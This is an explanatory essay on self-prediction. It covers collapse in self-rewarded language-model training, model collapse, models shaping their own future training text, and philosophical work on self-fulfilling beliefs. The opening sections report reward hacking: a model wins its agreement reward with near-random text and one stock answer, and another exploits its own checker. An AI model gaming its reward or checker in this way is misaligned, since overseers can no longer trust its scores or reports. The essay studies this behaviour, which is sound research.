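Language models learn to solve mathematical problems partly by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer. This requires someone to know the answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without known answers. They had it answer each problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. In effect, they rewarded the model for giving its most predictable answer.

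This worked surprisingly well at first. The model's accuracy on problems outside the training set roughly doubled, and with two of the three training sets it matched that of a model trained on the correct answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its reward had risen close to the maximum because it was rewarded for agreeing with itself.

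He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with five rewards that a model can calculate from its own outputs. Even with the most stable settings they could find, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How it collapsed depended on the reward. When they rewarded the model for giving high probability to its whole answer, the answers became very short, because every extra word lowers the total probability. When they rewarded it for being certain of each next word, it repeated itself, which made its text easy to predict, just as staying in a dark room makes an agent's sensory inputs easy to predict.

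He and colleagues explain the early success and the later failure by the same process, which they call sharpening. Suppose a model gives its most common answer with probability *p*. If training fully optimised the reward for agreement before taking a new vote, the probability would become

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the previous version of the model. If e^(1/β) is 2, a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.92. (Actual training moves only part of the way each time.) The formula makes no reference to whether the answer is correct. If the model's favourite answers are mostly right, it becomes more accurate, and otherwise it becomes more confident in its mistakes.

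Researchers checked this by training a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for certainty. On 22 of them, the model became more confident, but its answer stayed right or wrong as before. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. So the early improvement mostly came from making better use of what the model had already learned. This can still be useful. Training on problems the model got wrong even corrected its answers to two other problems, apparently because it became more confident in general and its best guesses on those two were right.

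Encouraging the model to explore doesn't solve the problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that if the encouragement treats all answers alike, it preserves the order of their probabilities. A wrong answer at 60% and a right one at 40% might move to 55% and 45%, but the wrong answer remains more likely. Exploration helped the bacterium because running towards food produced a new input. Here, the model can produce a different answer, but it gets no information about which answer is right.

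### Why more problems made it worse

Sharpening explains why a model becomes confident in its mistakes, but not why it gives one answer to every problem. A clue comes from experiments by He and colleagues, in which training on 128 problems or fewer was stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. This is the opposite of most kinds of learning, where more data makes a model more reliable.

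Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Some of a model's parameters matter mainly for one problem, while others affect all of them, such as a general preference for a certain number. With *N* problems, each problem's own parameters receive only 1/*N* of the training signal, but the shared ones receive all of it. More problems therefore slow down the process by which the model settles on a separate answer to each, and a small shared preference has longer to grow. In Ding's simplified model, with two possible answers and three votes per problem, collapse begins at about

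N = 2.6 / (λ² × G)

problems. Here λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem compared with the problem's own parameter, and *G* is larger the less confident the model is at the start. If the model begins by giving its preferred answer 62% of the time, *G* is about 0.51. A λ of 0.1 then gives a threshold of about 500 problems, and a λ of 0.2 gives about 130. If the model starts out at least 79% confident on every problem, it never collapses, however many problems there are.

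Ding tested the idea on a small network similar to a language model. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory was less reliable at predicting which networks would collapse, and it underestimated the risk, partly because the way problems affect one another changes during training.

### What a collapsed model still knows

A model that has collapsed into giving the same answer to everything can still keep much of its ability to reason. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge before and after they collapsed in mathematical training. Models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer did about as well as before. They had learned to insert a stock answer at the end, but much of their reasoning stayed intact. Models rewarded for certainty got worse on these tests, so their collapse also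 damaged abilities they need for other tasks.

The most effective remedies add something the model's current behaviour can't change. Shafayat and colleagues could tell when to stop training by checking the model against correct answers to just 1% of the problems. They also used the model's majority answers from before training as fixed targets. This made training much more stable, similar to how a fixed target protects a representation from collapse. These targets keep the original model's mistakes, but the model can't make them easier to match by changing its behaviour.

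He and colleagues had a model check its own work on arithmetic puzzles that involved combining given numbers to reach a target. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. The checks became less accurate around step 200, when the model began to exploit its own checker, but they recovered, and the model continued to improve. Self-checking worked here because the model had to judge whether a sum was correct, which doesn't depend on whether the model agrees with itself. Running a program or checking a formal proof provides stronger evidence because the model's opinion doesn't affect the result.

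### Learning from one's own writing

A model can also lose knowledge when nobody rewards it for agreeing with itself. Suppose a model learns how common each word is from a 100-word text, then writes 100 words for its successor to learn from, and so on. A word with a 1% chance of appearing at each position has a 37% chance of not appearing in those 100 words. If it doesn't appear, the successor gives it a probability of zero, and no later model will use it.

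On average, a word's frequency stays the same from one model to the next, because it can appear too often as well as too rarely. But a word that disappears doesn't come back, so the vocabulary shrinks. Text with fewer different words is also easier to predict. Successive models would therefore predict their own writing with smaller and smaller errors while capturing less and less of how people write.

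Researchers call this model collapse. As Ding points out, it differs from the failure in self-rewarded training, where the reward pushes the model towards agreement. Here, chance alone removes the rare words. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far findings about one failure apply to the other. The remedies they list for model collapse include mixing in other data and reliably checking what the model has written. If half of every new text came from people, for instance, a lost word could return.

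### When a model's words come back to it

In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) asked what would happen as language models encountered more of their own writing. They pointed out that a language model's outputs change the world of text, since people publish them, follow their advice and pick up their phrases. Most people at the time thought of language models as pure predictors that learned from text without acting on it. The models had no quick way to perceive their effects on text, and a related paper, Kulveit's *Bridging Predictive Minds*, describes this missing feedback as the main difference between language models and active inference agents.

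They expected the loop to close through continual training, better memory or live access to the internet. They also predicted that models would become more aware of themselves and that the models' beliefs would increasingly "pull" the world towards them, though they labelled both predictions speculative. Suppose a model finds a good way to explain a formula. Students learn the explanation and put it in their own articles, and the next model trains on those articles. If that model contains the same explanation, training strengthens it. Kulveit and Hadshar stress that nothing in this process requires the model to want anything.

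The essay is now partly out of date, because language models routinely act in closed loops. A model writing code, for example, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. But this loop happens within a task, usually without changing the model's parameters, and when developers do train a model on its attempts, they mostly reward success at the task. The essay was about a slower loop, in which a model's writing makes later text easier for its successors to predict.

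The argument about that slower loop also has a gap. Training rewards the next model for predicting the articles, but not for having influenced them, so steering might again need the selection step that Krueger and colleagues had to add in their simplest test. Explanations that spread would still become easier to predict, so a model could make later text more like its own without any training pressure to do so.

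The claim about self-awareness is testable if it means something narrow, such as a model recognising its own writing. Researchers could train one copy of a model on data that includes its own outputs and another on data that includes the same amount of text from a different model, then compare how well each copy recognises its own writing. Comparing newer models with older ones wouldn't settle the question, because they also differ in many other ways.

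Researchers could also measure a model's influence on the world. They could keep unchanged copies of a widely used model and a similar model that hardly anyone used, then measure the surprisal each assigns to what people write in later years. If people's writing became easier to predict mainly for the widely used model, that model had probably influenced it. Testing whether training *favours* such influence would require several separate lines of models. In one condition, each line would train on text its own predecessors had influenced. In the other, the lines would swap texts before every round of training, which would remove any advantage a line could gain from its own influence. Stronger influence in the lines that kept their own texts would therefore be evidence that training had selected for it.

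## Can an agent predict its own choices?

An agent with a delusion box can predict its inputs perfectly because its prediction doesn't affect what the box displays. Predicting one's own choices can be harder, because the prediction may affect the choice. A woman who is sure she will go running tomorrow morning may not bother to set an alarm, and then she oversleeps.

Let *p* be the probability she gives to going for the run, and let *f(p)* be the real probability once her prediction has had its effect. Her prediction is correct if

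p = f(p)

A value of *p* that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. There may be one, several or none, depending on how she reacts to her own predictions.

### How many predictions can come true?

Suppose confidence makes her careless, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. If she is certain she will run, she has a 40% chance of running. If she is certain she won't, she worries, sets two alarms and has a 90% chance of running. Only a prediction of 60% is correct. If she starts at 100% and keeps revising her prediction to match how often she runs, it moves to 40%, 70%, 55% and eventually settles at 60%.

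Now suppose she runs mainly when she expects to, with f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. She is right if she is certain she will run, right if she is certain she won't, and also right if she gives herself an even chance. (Both formulas are invented.)

Finally, suppose she always does the opposite of what she predicts, so every prediction she makes is wrong. She runs if she gives running a probability below one half, and otherwise she stays in bed.

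The contrarian has no fixed point because her behaviour jumps at one half. If *f* has no jumps, the real probability must equal the prediction for some *p*, because it can't be lower than the prediction when *p* is 0 or higher when *p* is 1.

In 1954 the political scientist Herbert Simon applied this reasoning to election forecasts. A published forecast may draw voters to the leading candidate or rally them to the underdog. Simon showed that if voters' reactions change smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. Many people had concluded that publishing a forecast would always make it wrong.

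For example, suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each point by which a forecast exceeds 50% costs her half a point. Publishing 52% would give her 51%, but a forecast of 51.3% would be correct. If each point gained her half a point instead, the correct forecast would be 54%. To find these numbers, the forecaster must know how voters react to the forecast, which a poll taken before publication doesn't measure.

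### A box that does the opposite

Even a very simple machine can defeat attempts to predict what it will do. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Anyone who wants to predict its next flash must first enter the prediction into the box, which then flashes the other color.

The box seems to conflict with a famous claim about determinism. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle. Such an intelligence could calculate everything that would ever happen in a deterministic universe, including the colour of the box's next flash, but its answer would be wrong if it had to tell the box first.

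Ismael replies that determinism doesn't make such an intelligence possible inside the universe. The past determines the future only if all of the past is included. However many facts a predictor has collected, something it hasn't detected could still interfere, and no collection of facts includes the fact that there is nothing else. In relativity, even the near future depends partly on events too far away for any signal from them to have reached the predictor yet.

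Suppose a predictor must tell a box whether it will flash red or green, and the box then flashes the other color. The predictor will be wrong even if it has all the relevant information. To predict the flash, it has to know what it will tell the box. If it works out that it will answer "green", it should expect red and change its answer to "red", but then it should expect green. More time or computing power doesn't help. The task is trivial for a predictor that keeps its prediction to itself, or for an onlooker who hears somebody else's answer, so the difficulty doesn't come from the box's complexity.

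A predictor that can answer with a probability can partly avoid being contradicted by the agent it predicts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses a machine that asks a reflective oracle which of two symbols it is more likely to print, then prints the other. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. If the oracle picks its answer at random with equal probability, the machine prints each symbol half the time, so "equally likely" is a correct forecast and the only consistent one.

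This forecast is correct but useless, because each symbol still has a surprisal of 1 bit, as it would for somebody who knew nothing about the machine. An agent that wants low surprisal should therefore avoid contrarians and not act as one itself.

### Does knowing yourself change you?

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even a deterministic machine couldn't predict itself completely. It would need a complete description of its own current state, but storing the description changes that state, so the description is always out of date.

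Ten years later the brain scientist Donald MacKay applied a similar argument to choice. Suppose a neuroscientist knows the complete state of a woman's brain and calculates that she will choose tea. If she came to believe this, her brain would change, and the calculation would no longer describe it. The neuroscientist might find a fixed point, another prediction that would be true if she believed it. But its truth would depend on her believing it, so she could reject it without being mistaken. Onlookers can therefore be right about what she will choose, even though she doesn't have to believe any prediction of it to avoid a mistake.

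People may still be good at predicting themselves. The woman's belief that she will brush her teeth tonight changes something in her brain, but she will brush them whatever she believes. *f* is therefore almost flat, and predicting herself is no harder than predicting a neighbour with the same habits. Ismael likewise thinks forecasters can ignore such effects when predicting tides, but not in social life, where people often react to what others expect of them.

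### Predictions that make themselves true

An oracle can't correctly answer the question "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?", but it can't be wrong if someone asks which answer it is about to display. Ismael compares making a decision to answering the second question. A woman who asks herself what she will decide to have for dinner can't get it wrong, because whatever she settles on is her decision. She also can't learn the answer by waiting, because there is no answer until she decides.

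The physicist Seth Lloyd argues instead that people can't foresee their decisions because predicting a decision takes at least as much computation as making it. Ismael considers this irrelevant, because even if the woman had a fast and perfect simulation of herself, she could look at the result and then do something else.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked in the 1950s how "I'm going to be sick" differs from "I'm going for a walk". Both describe the speaker's future, but the speaker would defend the first with evidence, such as nausea, and the second with reasons for taking a walk. Anscombe held that people normally know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what is in the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't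 match, the man bought the wrong things.

David Velleman went further and identified an intention with a belief. On his account, to intend to walk home is to expect to walk home, and the expectation helps cause the walk because people want to know what they are doing. Someone who is walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly can't think why will stop until she remembers. Doing what she expected to do spares her that confusion, so her expectations guide her actions. On this account, the wish to avoid surprise, which seemed to keep an agent motionless in a dark room, leads a person to do what she planned.

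In a well-known counterexample from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He intends to make ten but doubts that the bottom sheets are legible. If he can intend what he doesn't expect, an intention isn't simply an expectation of success. Ismael's view avoids this problem by separating a decision from the forecast that follows it. On this view, an agent is never wrong about what she has decided, but she may not carry it out. Deciding to raise her hand should make her nearly certain that she will, while deciding to exercise all month should raise her expectations much less.

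### Choosing what to be right about

The woman who runs mainly when she expects to can predict herself perfectly by being certain that she will run or certain that she won't, because she then does what she expects. Her surprisal is zero in both cases. Giving herself an even chance of running would also be correct, but her surprisal would then be 1 bit every morning, so an agent that minimised surprisal would reject that prediction. Minimising surprisal gives her no reason to prefer running every day to never running.

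When whichever prediction an agent makes about her own action will come true, neither accuracy nor more evidence can tell her which one to make, so she needs another basis for choosing. Ismael says that preferences determine the choice where the demand for truth no longer settles it. In active inference, a fixed prior would determine it.

*FixDT* (Demski, 2023) turns this into a decision theory with two rules. An agent may adopt only predictions that it thinks would come true if it adopted them, and among these it adopts the ones with the best expected results. The theory doesn't need a separate list of actions. For example, an engineer could wire a robot's motor to run when the robot is confident that the motor will run. The robot then acts by settling on a prediction, just as it might influence anything else that responds to its beliefs.

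Demski doubts that such an agent could learn what it controls. Suppose the woman is certain that she will never run, and so she never does. She wonders whether she would run if she expected to. Under one false theory, her real chance of running is always half the chance she predicts. When she predicts zero, this theory and the truth both imply that she will stay in bed, so staying in bed can't show her that the theory is false. To test it, she would have to adopt a prediction that she thinks is false, which the first rule forbids. She therefore never learns what would happen if she made a different prediction, just as the beekeepers in the earlier experiment never learned about the bees they avoided.

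Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. If she predicts a 60% chance of running, she runs 65% of the time, and if she raises her prediction to 65%, she runs 72% of the time. The evidence keeps raising her prediction towards certainty. If she starts at 40%, the evidence lowers it towards zero. Demski calls these endpoints attractive and calls 50% repulsive, because the evidence moves her prediction away from it unless she starts at exactly 50%. An agent can plausibly learn the attractive fixed points, but they may be the bad ones.

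Demski illustrates this with a news network that forecasts bank runs. Its reports frighten depositors, so about 5% more banks fail than it forecast. If it forecasts 20 failures, there are 21, and if it honestly raises its next forecast to 21, there are 22. The network could borrow an idea from active inference and bias its forecasts towards the outcome it wants by cutting them by 10%. If it published 18 instead of 20, about 19 banks would fail, and the number of failures would keep falling. But the published numbers would no longer be honest forecasts, and viewers who noticed could reverse the cut.

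In a review of *FixDT*, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy is less worried about being limited to attractive fixed points, and sketches how an agent could use them to learn what it controls. The agent sees two switches. One responds to its predictions and the other moves at random, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The responsive switch's chance of being up is further from 50% than the agent predicts. With the response Kosoy suggests, an agent that considers both possibilities equally likely can consistently predict that the first switch has a 68% chance of being up. If the agent controls that switch, it is up 85% of the time, and otherwise 50%. After enough trials, the agent can tell whether it controls the switch, and as it becomes surer that it does, its predictions approach certainty. If the responsive switch's chance of being up were instead closer to 50% than predicted, the only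 consistent prediction at the start would be 50%, and the agent would have nothing to choose.

### Believing that you will win

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026), an essay mentored by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to come true when the agent holds it. "I will pick up that glass of water" fits this definition, but "the sun will rise" doesn't. Believing "I will be hydrated" also makes it more likely, but only because the person picks up the glass, so the essay counts it as a goal. The essay is mainly about language models, which produce their outputs by predicting them.

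Ngo's own version of this idea tries to do without Demski's second rule, which requires an agent to compare all the predictions that would come true. Active inference offers an alternative, in which the agent raises its belief in what it wants and lets its other beliefs adjust. Ngo tests this on a runner with these beliefs about next month's race:

- If she trains, she has a 0.36 chance of winning.
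- If she doesn't, she has a 0.04 chance.
- She has a 0.25 chance of training.

Together, these beliefs imply a 0.12 chance of winning, since 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12. Suppose she wants to win, and therefore fixes her belief that she will win at 0.28. If she doesn't change her beliefs about the effect of training, she can keep her beliefs consistent only by raising her belief that she will train to 0.75. That belief is self-fulfilling, so she becomes three times as likely to train.

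Ngo finds two faults in this. First, if she wants to win and training has no other downside, she should train for certain. Nothing justifies stopping at 0.75, a number that depends on how far she happened to raise her belief in winning. Second, if she raises that belief above 0.36, no amount of training will make her beliefs consistent. At 0.5, for instance, she would have to exaggerate how much training helps her, and that error could make her other beliefs wrong too.

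The proposed repair is to pull the belief in winning gently upwards without fixing it at any value. Evidence constrains the 0.36 and the 0.04, but not the belief about training, because any value of that belief would come true. Even a weak pull can therefore move that belief all the way to 1. In an invented example, a strong pull raises the 0.36 to 0.46, a pull a tenth as strong raises it to 0.37, and one a hundredth as strong raises it to 0.361. She trains in all three cases, but the weakest pull hardly distorts her view of her chances. Ngo suggests that a fully rational agent is the limiting case, in which the pull is arbitrarily weak.

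This would solve a problem active inference has had since the example of the agent near the heat source, which needed a false theory of temperature in order to move. But the solution works so smoothly because the runner has no evidence about whether she will train. Most people have years of such evidence. Someone who has abandoned every previous training plan has good reason to expect to abandon this one, and a gentle pull may not change that expectation. The woman who was certain she would never run has the same problem. If her prediction rose slightly, to 5%, her real chance of running would be less than 1%, and the evidence would pull her prediction back down. Ngo leaves open whether such an agent could reach the best of its consistent sets of beliefs.

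Long-term ambitions raise a related difficulty. Few Olympic medallists expected a medal when they took up their sport, so for most of them a medal wasn't yet a goal by the essay's definition. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* suggests that beliefs about diet and exercise could adapt to a lasting bias towards "I will win a medal". A bias strong enough to do this sounds much more like a fixed prior than a slight influence.

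### Ideal agents that watch themselves choose

Mathematicians have also studied self-prediction in ideal agents like those Ring and Orseau gave the delusion box to. The standard ideal agent, AIXI, chooses each action by searching through all possible futures, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of this search with self-prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, is uncertain how it will act in the future and learns to predict this from its past actions. It then picks the next action that would bring the most reward if it behaved as predicted from then on.

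Suppose door A leads to a room with a button worth 10 points, and door B is worth 5 points immediately. AIXI chooses A because it assumes it will press the button. If Self-AIXI predicts only a 30% chance that it will press the button, it values A at 3 points and chooses B. Once inside the room, it would certainly press the button, since that is the best next action. If it recognises from its other choices that it always takes the best next action, it will come to expect that it would press the button, and it will value A more highly. It learns to predict its own improvements this way, and each improved prediction lets it choose a little better.

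Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. In experiments with simple approximations of both agents, the self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in two. But the proof needs two substantial assumptions. Self-AIXI must include its actual way of acting among the possibilities it considers, and its later mistakes can't lose it much more reward after an action it rejects than after the one it takes. The doors example doesn't meet the second assumption, because the agent expects to get 7 points less than it could behind A and loses nothing behind B. If it doesn't learn about itself from other choices, it may keep choosing B and never find out that it would have pressed the button.

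The assumption about the agent's own policy is hard to satisfy. If that policy is missing from the agent's list of possibilities, adding it changes how the agent predicts itself. The agent may then choose differently, in which case the added policy is no longer its own. So the list also has to be a kind of fixed point, containing the policy that the agent follows when it uses that list. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a list using a reflective oracle, whose random answers in balanced cases prevent contradictions. They don't resolve the other assumption, which they call slightly unnatural. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids it by making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random, so that the agent sometimes walks through door A and discovers what it does there. The paper proves that, with this change, the agent eventually comes close to the best possible performance.

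Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines them. Its agents consider possible universes, each containing both the agent and its surroundings, and predict their inputs and actions together. An agent's choice can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting gives it more points whatever the copy does, and both will get 1 point. An agent that takes its own choice as a sign of what its copy will do expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from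 defecting, so it cooperates.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if such an agent gives some initial probability to the universe it is in, its predictions of its inputs and its own actions will almost certainly converge to the truth. They also construct sets of possible universes that meet this condition, though no real computer could run the resulting agents exactly.

The theorem covers what the agent will do and what will happen to it as a result. It doesn't guarantee that the agent is right about what would follow from actions it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when several of these agents interact, each ends up acting almost as well as possible according to its own beliefs. They need further conditions to show that it acts well given how similar the agents really are. An agent can therefore come to predict its own choices perfectly and still choose badly, like the government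 that kept inflation high.

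## Is predicting a world one controls the same as understanding it?

People usually take successful prediction as a sign of understanding, but it is a less reliable sign when the predictor controls what she predicts. An astronomer who can predict the next eclipse presumably knows something about how the moon moves. The woman who closed her window knew no more about the weather than before, even though she could now predict her room's temperature better than months of study would have allowed. Whether she was missing anything depends on what understanding is, which philosophers dispute.

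### Three rooms

Walters (2025), in *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, argues that the goal of understanding is prediction. Walters asks what understanding is for, as a biologist might ask about a wing. People who understand a subject can, for example, explain it and answer questions about it. Walters reasons that these skills must be useful for more than gaining further understanding, because otherwise someone who already understood everything would have no use for them. Prediction meets this requirement, since even that person would benefit from predicting what happens next.

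Several philosophers of science think that prediction and understanding compete as goals. Ecologists, for example, have statistical models that predict well but are very hard to understand, and simplified models that are easy to understand but predict less well. Walters replies that people can learn to understand the difficult models with enough time and effort, and uses three imaginary rooms to argue that the conflict is only apparent.

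A familiar example is a person sitting in a dark room, who predicts darkness perfectly but seems to understand nothing. This suggests that prediction and understanding are different goals.

In the imaginary room, a person ignores everything outside and attends only to a fictional world of her own. Her predictions are again perfect, but, much like the agent with the delusion box, she understands nothing about the real world. Walters allows that the fiction might teach her something, as novels teach their readers. On a strict view, though, this room also seems to show that someone can predict perfectly without understanding.

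In the transparent room, a person deals with the real world, and all her predictions come true without effort. Walters compares this to doing a very familiar task in a very familiar place, or to having an oracle that always supplies the right prediction. Walters still finds the room unsettling, even though there seems to be no reason to deny that the person understands her surroundings, perhaps completely.

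A room that has both prediction and understanding can still be unsettling, and a conflict between the two can't explain why. Walters argues instead that all three rooms conflict with people's expectation that the world will change. Nobody could believe that the darkness or the fiction would last, so nobody would settle there. The transparent room couldn't exist, because it would have to fulfil all of a person's expectations, including the expectation that something unexpected will happen, and fulfilling that one would make another fail.

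The contradiction disappears if she assigns probabilities to her predictions. If she makes 100 predictions with 99% confidence in each, she expects about one to fail, so a single failure is consistent with what she expected.

A bigger gap in the argument is that Walters explains why people would leave the dark room, but not what they would know if they stayed. Someone locked inside for years would predict the darkness correctly the whole time and still learn nothing about the street outside. Walters could reply that this person would predict badly once they got out. That seems right, but then their understanding depends on how well they can predict situations they aren't in, which their success at predicting their present inputs doesn't measure.

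Walters also describes understanding as continually deciding how far to trust each piece of information. By that standard, an agent that has made its world predictable is poorly placed to understand it, because it has few chances to discover that it trusted the wrong information.

### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward holds that a good explanation lets us say what would have happened if things had been different, especially if somebody had intervened to change them. According to Walters's summary, Alison Hills lists six abilities that make up understanding why something is so. They include following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case with slightly different facts.

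An agent can predict its inputs perfectly without this last ability. The agent that controlled its room with a false model predicted everything correctly while it followed its usual rule, but it would have been wrong about what would happen if the heater broke.

On this view, the transparent room is ambiguous. If the oracle says only what will happen, the person inside knows, for example, that Tuesday's bus will be late, but not whether it would have been late without the roadworks. If the oracle also answers such questions, she has a much better claim to understand the buses.

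Walters could accept this, because the answer to a what-if question is also a prediction, though about conditions that may never arise. The two positions then differ mainly over which predictions an agent must get right to understand the world. An agent that only reduces the errors in its own inputs doesn't need accurate predictions about conditions that never arise.

Someone who had memorised a long enough list of answers could pass Woodward's test without grasping how they fit together, which is presumably why Hills also asks for explanations in one's own words. Nobody can answer every question about what would have happened, so understanding must come in degrees. The woman with the closed window can answer at least one such question, about what would happen if she opened it.

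A person also doesn't need to control something to answer such questions about it. An astronomer can work out how eclipses would change if the moon were further away, although nobody can move the moon.

### Understanding what we make

An older tradition ties understanding much more closely to control. In 1710 the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico argued that the true and the made are interchangeable. Daboin explains in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition* that "true" means something like "intelligible to its maker". For Vico, God understands everything because God made it and contains all its elements, while people look at nature from the outside and never have all of them.

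According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Vico thought that people can be certain of mathematics only because they invented it. They come closest to this certainty about nature through experiments, in which they make something similar to what they want to understand. Daboin argues that this is why Vico valued experimental physics so highly.

The idea still appeals to scientists. When researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a synthetic bacterial cell, they wrote a coded message into its DNA: "What I cannot build, I cannot understand." They based it on a line that the physicist Richard Feynman left on a blackboard. Esposito's *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* traces the idea back through Vico and Francis Bacon to the followers of Hippocrates in ancient Greece.

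People often produce a regularity without knowing why it holds. Bakers made bread rise for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast is alive. The makers of the synthetic cell copied most of its genome from an existing bacterium, so they could build it without knowing what every gene does. These examples cast doubt on Vico's view, which implies that an agent should understand the regularities it produces better than any others, and that steering might therefore lead to understanding.

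Vico's description of God suggests why makers may not fully understand what they make. God supplies every element, whereas a baker supplies flour, water and warmth and relies on yeast for the rest. A human maker can best explain the features she chose for a reason. A woman who shuts her window knows that this is why the air in her room is steady, but she doesn't know why the air outside is so changeable, because she didn't cause that.

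Even someone who creates an entire system may not know everything that follows from it. Whoever wrote the rules of chess could explain why a bishop always stays on squares of the same colour, but not whether White can always force a win.

People learn more from making something when they vary how they make it. A baker who tries less salt one day and a cooler oven the next finds out what each change does, and can answer some of Woodward's questions. This may be the best defence of Vico's respect for experiments. The agent with the false model of its room, by contrast, never varied its rule.

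### Is the brain an honest scientist?

Theorists of the predictive brain also disagree about how experiments relate to knowledge. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy compares the brain to a scientist testing hypotheses. On his account, the brain has no direct access to the world, so it can check its predictions only against its inputs and has to infer their causes. Action helps it collect evidence, as when someone who suspects a house is part of a film set walks round to look at the back.

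Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, reject the comparison between the brain and a scientist. They argue that an accurate belief is no use to an organism unless it leads to the right action. A woman falling downstairs might correctly predict that she will break her neck. The prediction would be excellent science, but it wouldn't help her. Her brain needs to treat the fall as improbable, despite the evidence, and get her back on her feet.

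Bruineberg and colleagues write that if the brain is a scientist, it is a "crooked and fraudulent" one that has decided in advance that the organism is alive. They quote Friston, who says an organism models itself and then tries to "harvest sensory evidence for that model".

In Hohwy's defence, making a biased prediction come true takes a lot of accurate knowledge. The falling woman has to know where the banister is. If her brain were as biased about the banister as it is about her survival, she would miss it. Bruineberg and colleagues allow that the true state of the surroundings can matter for some actions, but they deny that the purpose of perception is to discover it.

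Bruineberg and colleagues question whether an organism needs to infer anything in order to match its surroundings. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam synchronize, which happens because each one moves the beam slightly. An observer can then predict either clock's swing from the other's. Friston uses "inference" so broadly that each clock could count as having inferred the state of the other, even though neither has weighed any evidence. Bruineberg and colleagues think the movement of the whole system explains the match better than inference does.

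The clocks are a clear case of accurate prediction without understanding. They are weaker evidence about people, who can plan for things that aren't in front of them. Bruineberg and colleagues suspect that skills and a helpful environment explain much of this ability, but leave open whether it also requires internal representations.

Every experimenter interferes with the world. The interference is honest if its result depends on whether the hypothesis is true, and fraudulent if the result would be the same either way. Suppose a gardener believes that her compost makes beans grow taller. She can test this by spreading it on one row and leaving another row without it. If she instead spreads it everywhere and pulls out the short plants, the remaining beans will be tall whether or not the compost works, so she learns nothing about the compost from their height.

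Bruineberg and colleagues are right that an organism can't be neutral about its own survival, but it can still test impartially which actions help it survive. For example, someone who insists on being warm has good reason to find out which of her blankets is warmest.

### Does accuracy count if you changed the answer?

The gardener who pulled out her short beans correctly predicted that the rest would be tall. Philosophers have considered whether being right in this way makes a belief any better.

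Many philosophers hold that accuracy fundamentally makes a belief good as a belief, and that the rules of rational belief are ways of achieving accuracy. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves challenged this view with cases in which a belief affects its own truth or that of other beliefs. In the hardest case, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If Emily's confidence that there is a child in front of her is *x*, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − *x*/2. Each therefore has an even chance of coming out if she is certain that a child is there, and all ten will come out if she is certain that no child is there.

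In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017), Konek and Levinstein score an agent's beliefs by squaring the gap between her confidence in each statement and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), then adding up the squares. Lower totals are better.

- If Emily trusts her eyes, she makes no error about the child in front of her. The best she can do for each of the other ten is a confidence of 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. Her total is 2.5.
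- If she denies that the child is there, that error costs her 1. She can be certain, and right, that all the others will come out. Her total is 1.

She more than halves her inaccuracy by refusing to believe what she can see. Greaves suggested that anyone who values only accuracy must approve of this. The same strategy works with five children instead of ten.

Konek and Levinstein reply that one can judge either the act of adopting a belief or the belief itself. People judge an act by its effects, so if Emily cares only about accuracy, her best act is to deny that the child is there. But they judge a belief by how well it fits the world. Once all ten children are on their way out, Emily knows that a set of beliefs identical to hers, except that it includes the child in front of her, would fit better and score 0. Konek and Levinstein call her beliefs irrational because she knows of this more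 accurate set, even though she can't adopt it without changing what the other children do.

They make the same point with an example about God. If God believes there is light when there isn't, the belief has no merit as a belief, even if it then causes the light. Once the light is there, the belief is good because it is true, not because it made itself true.

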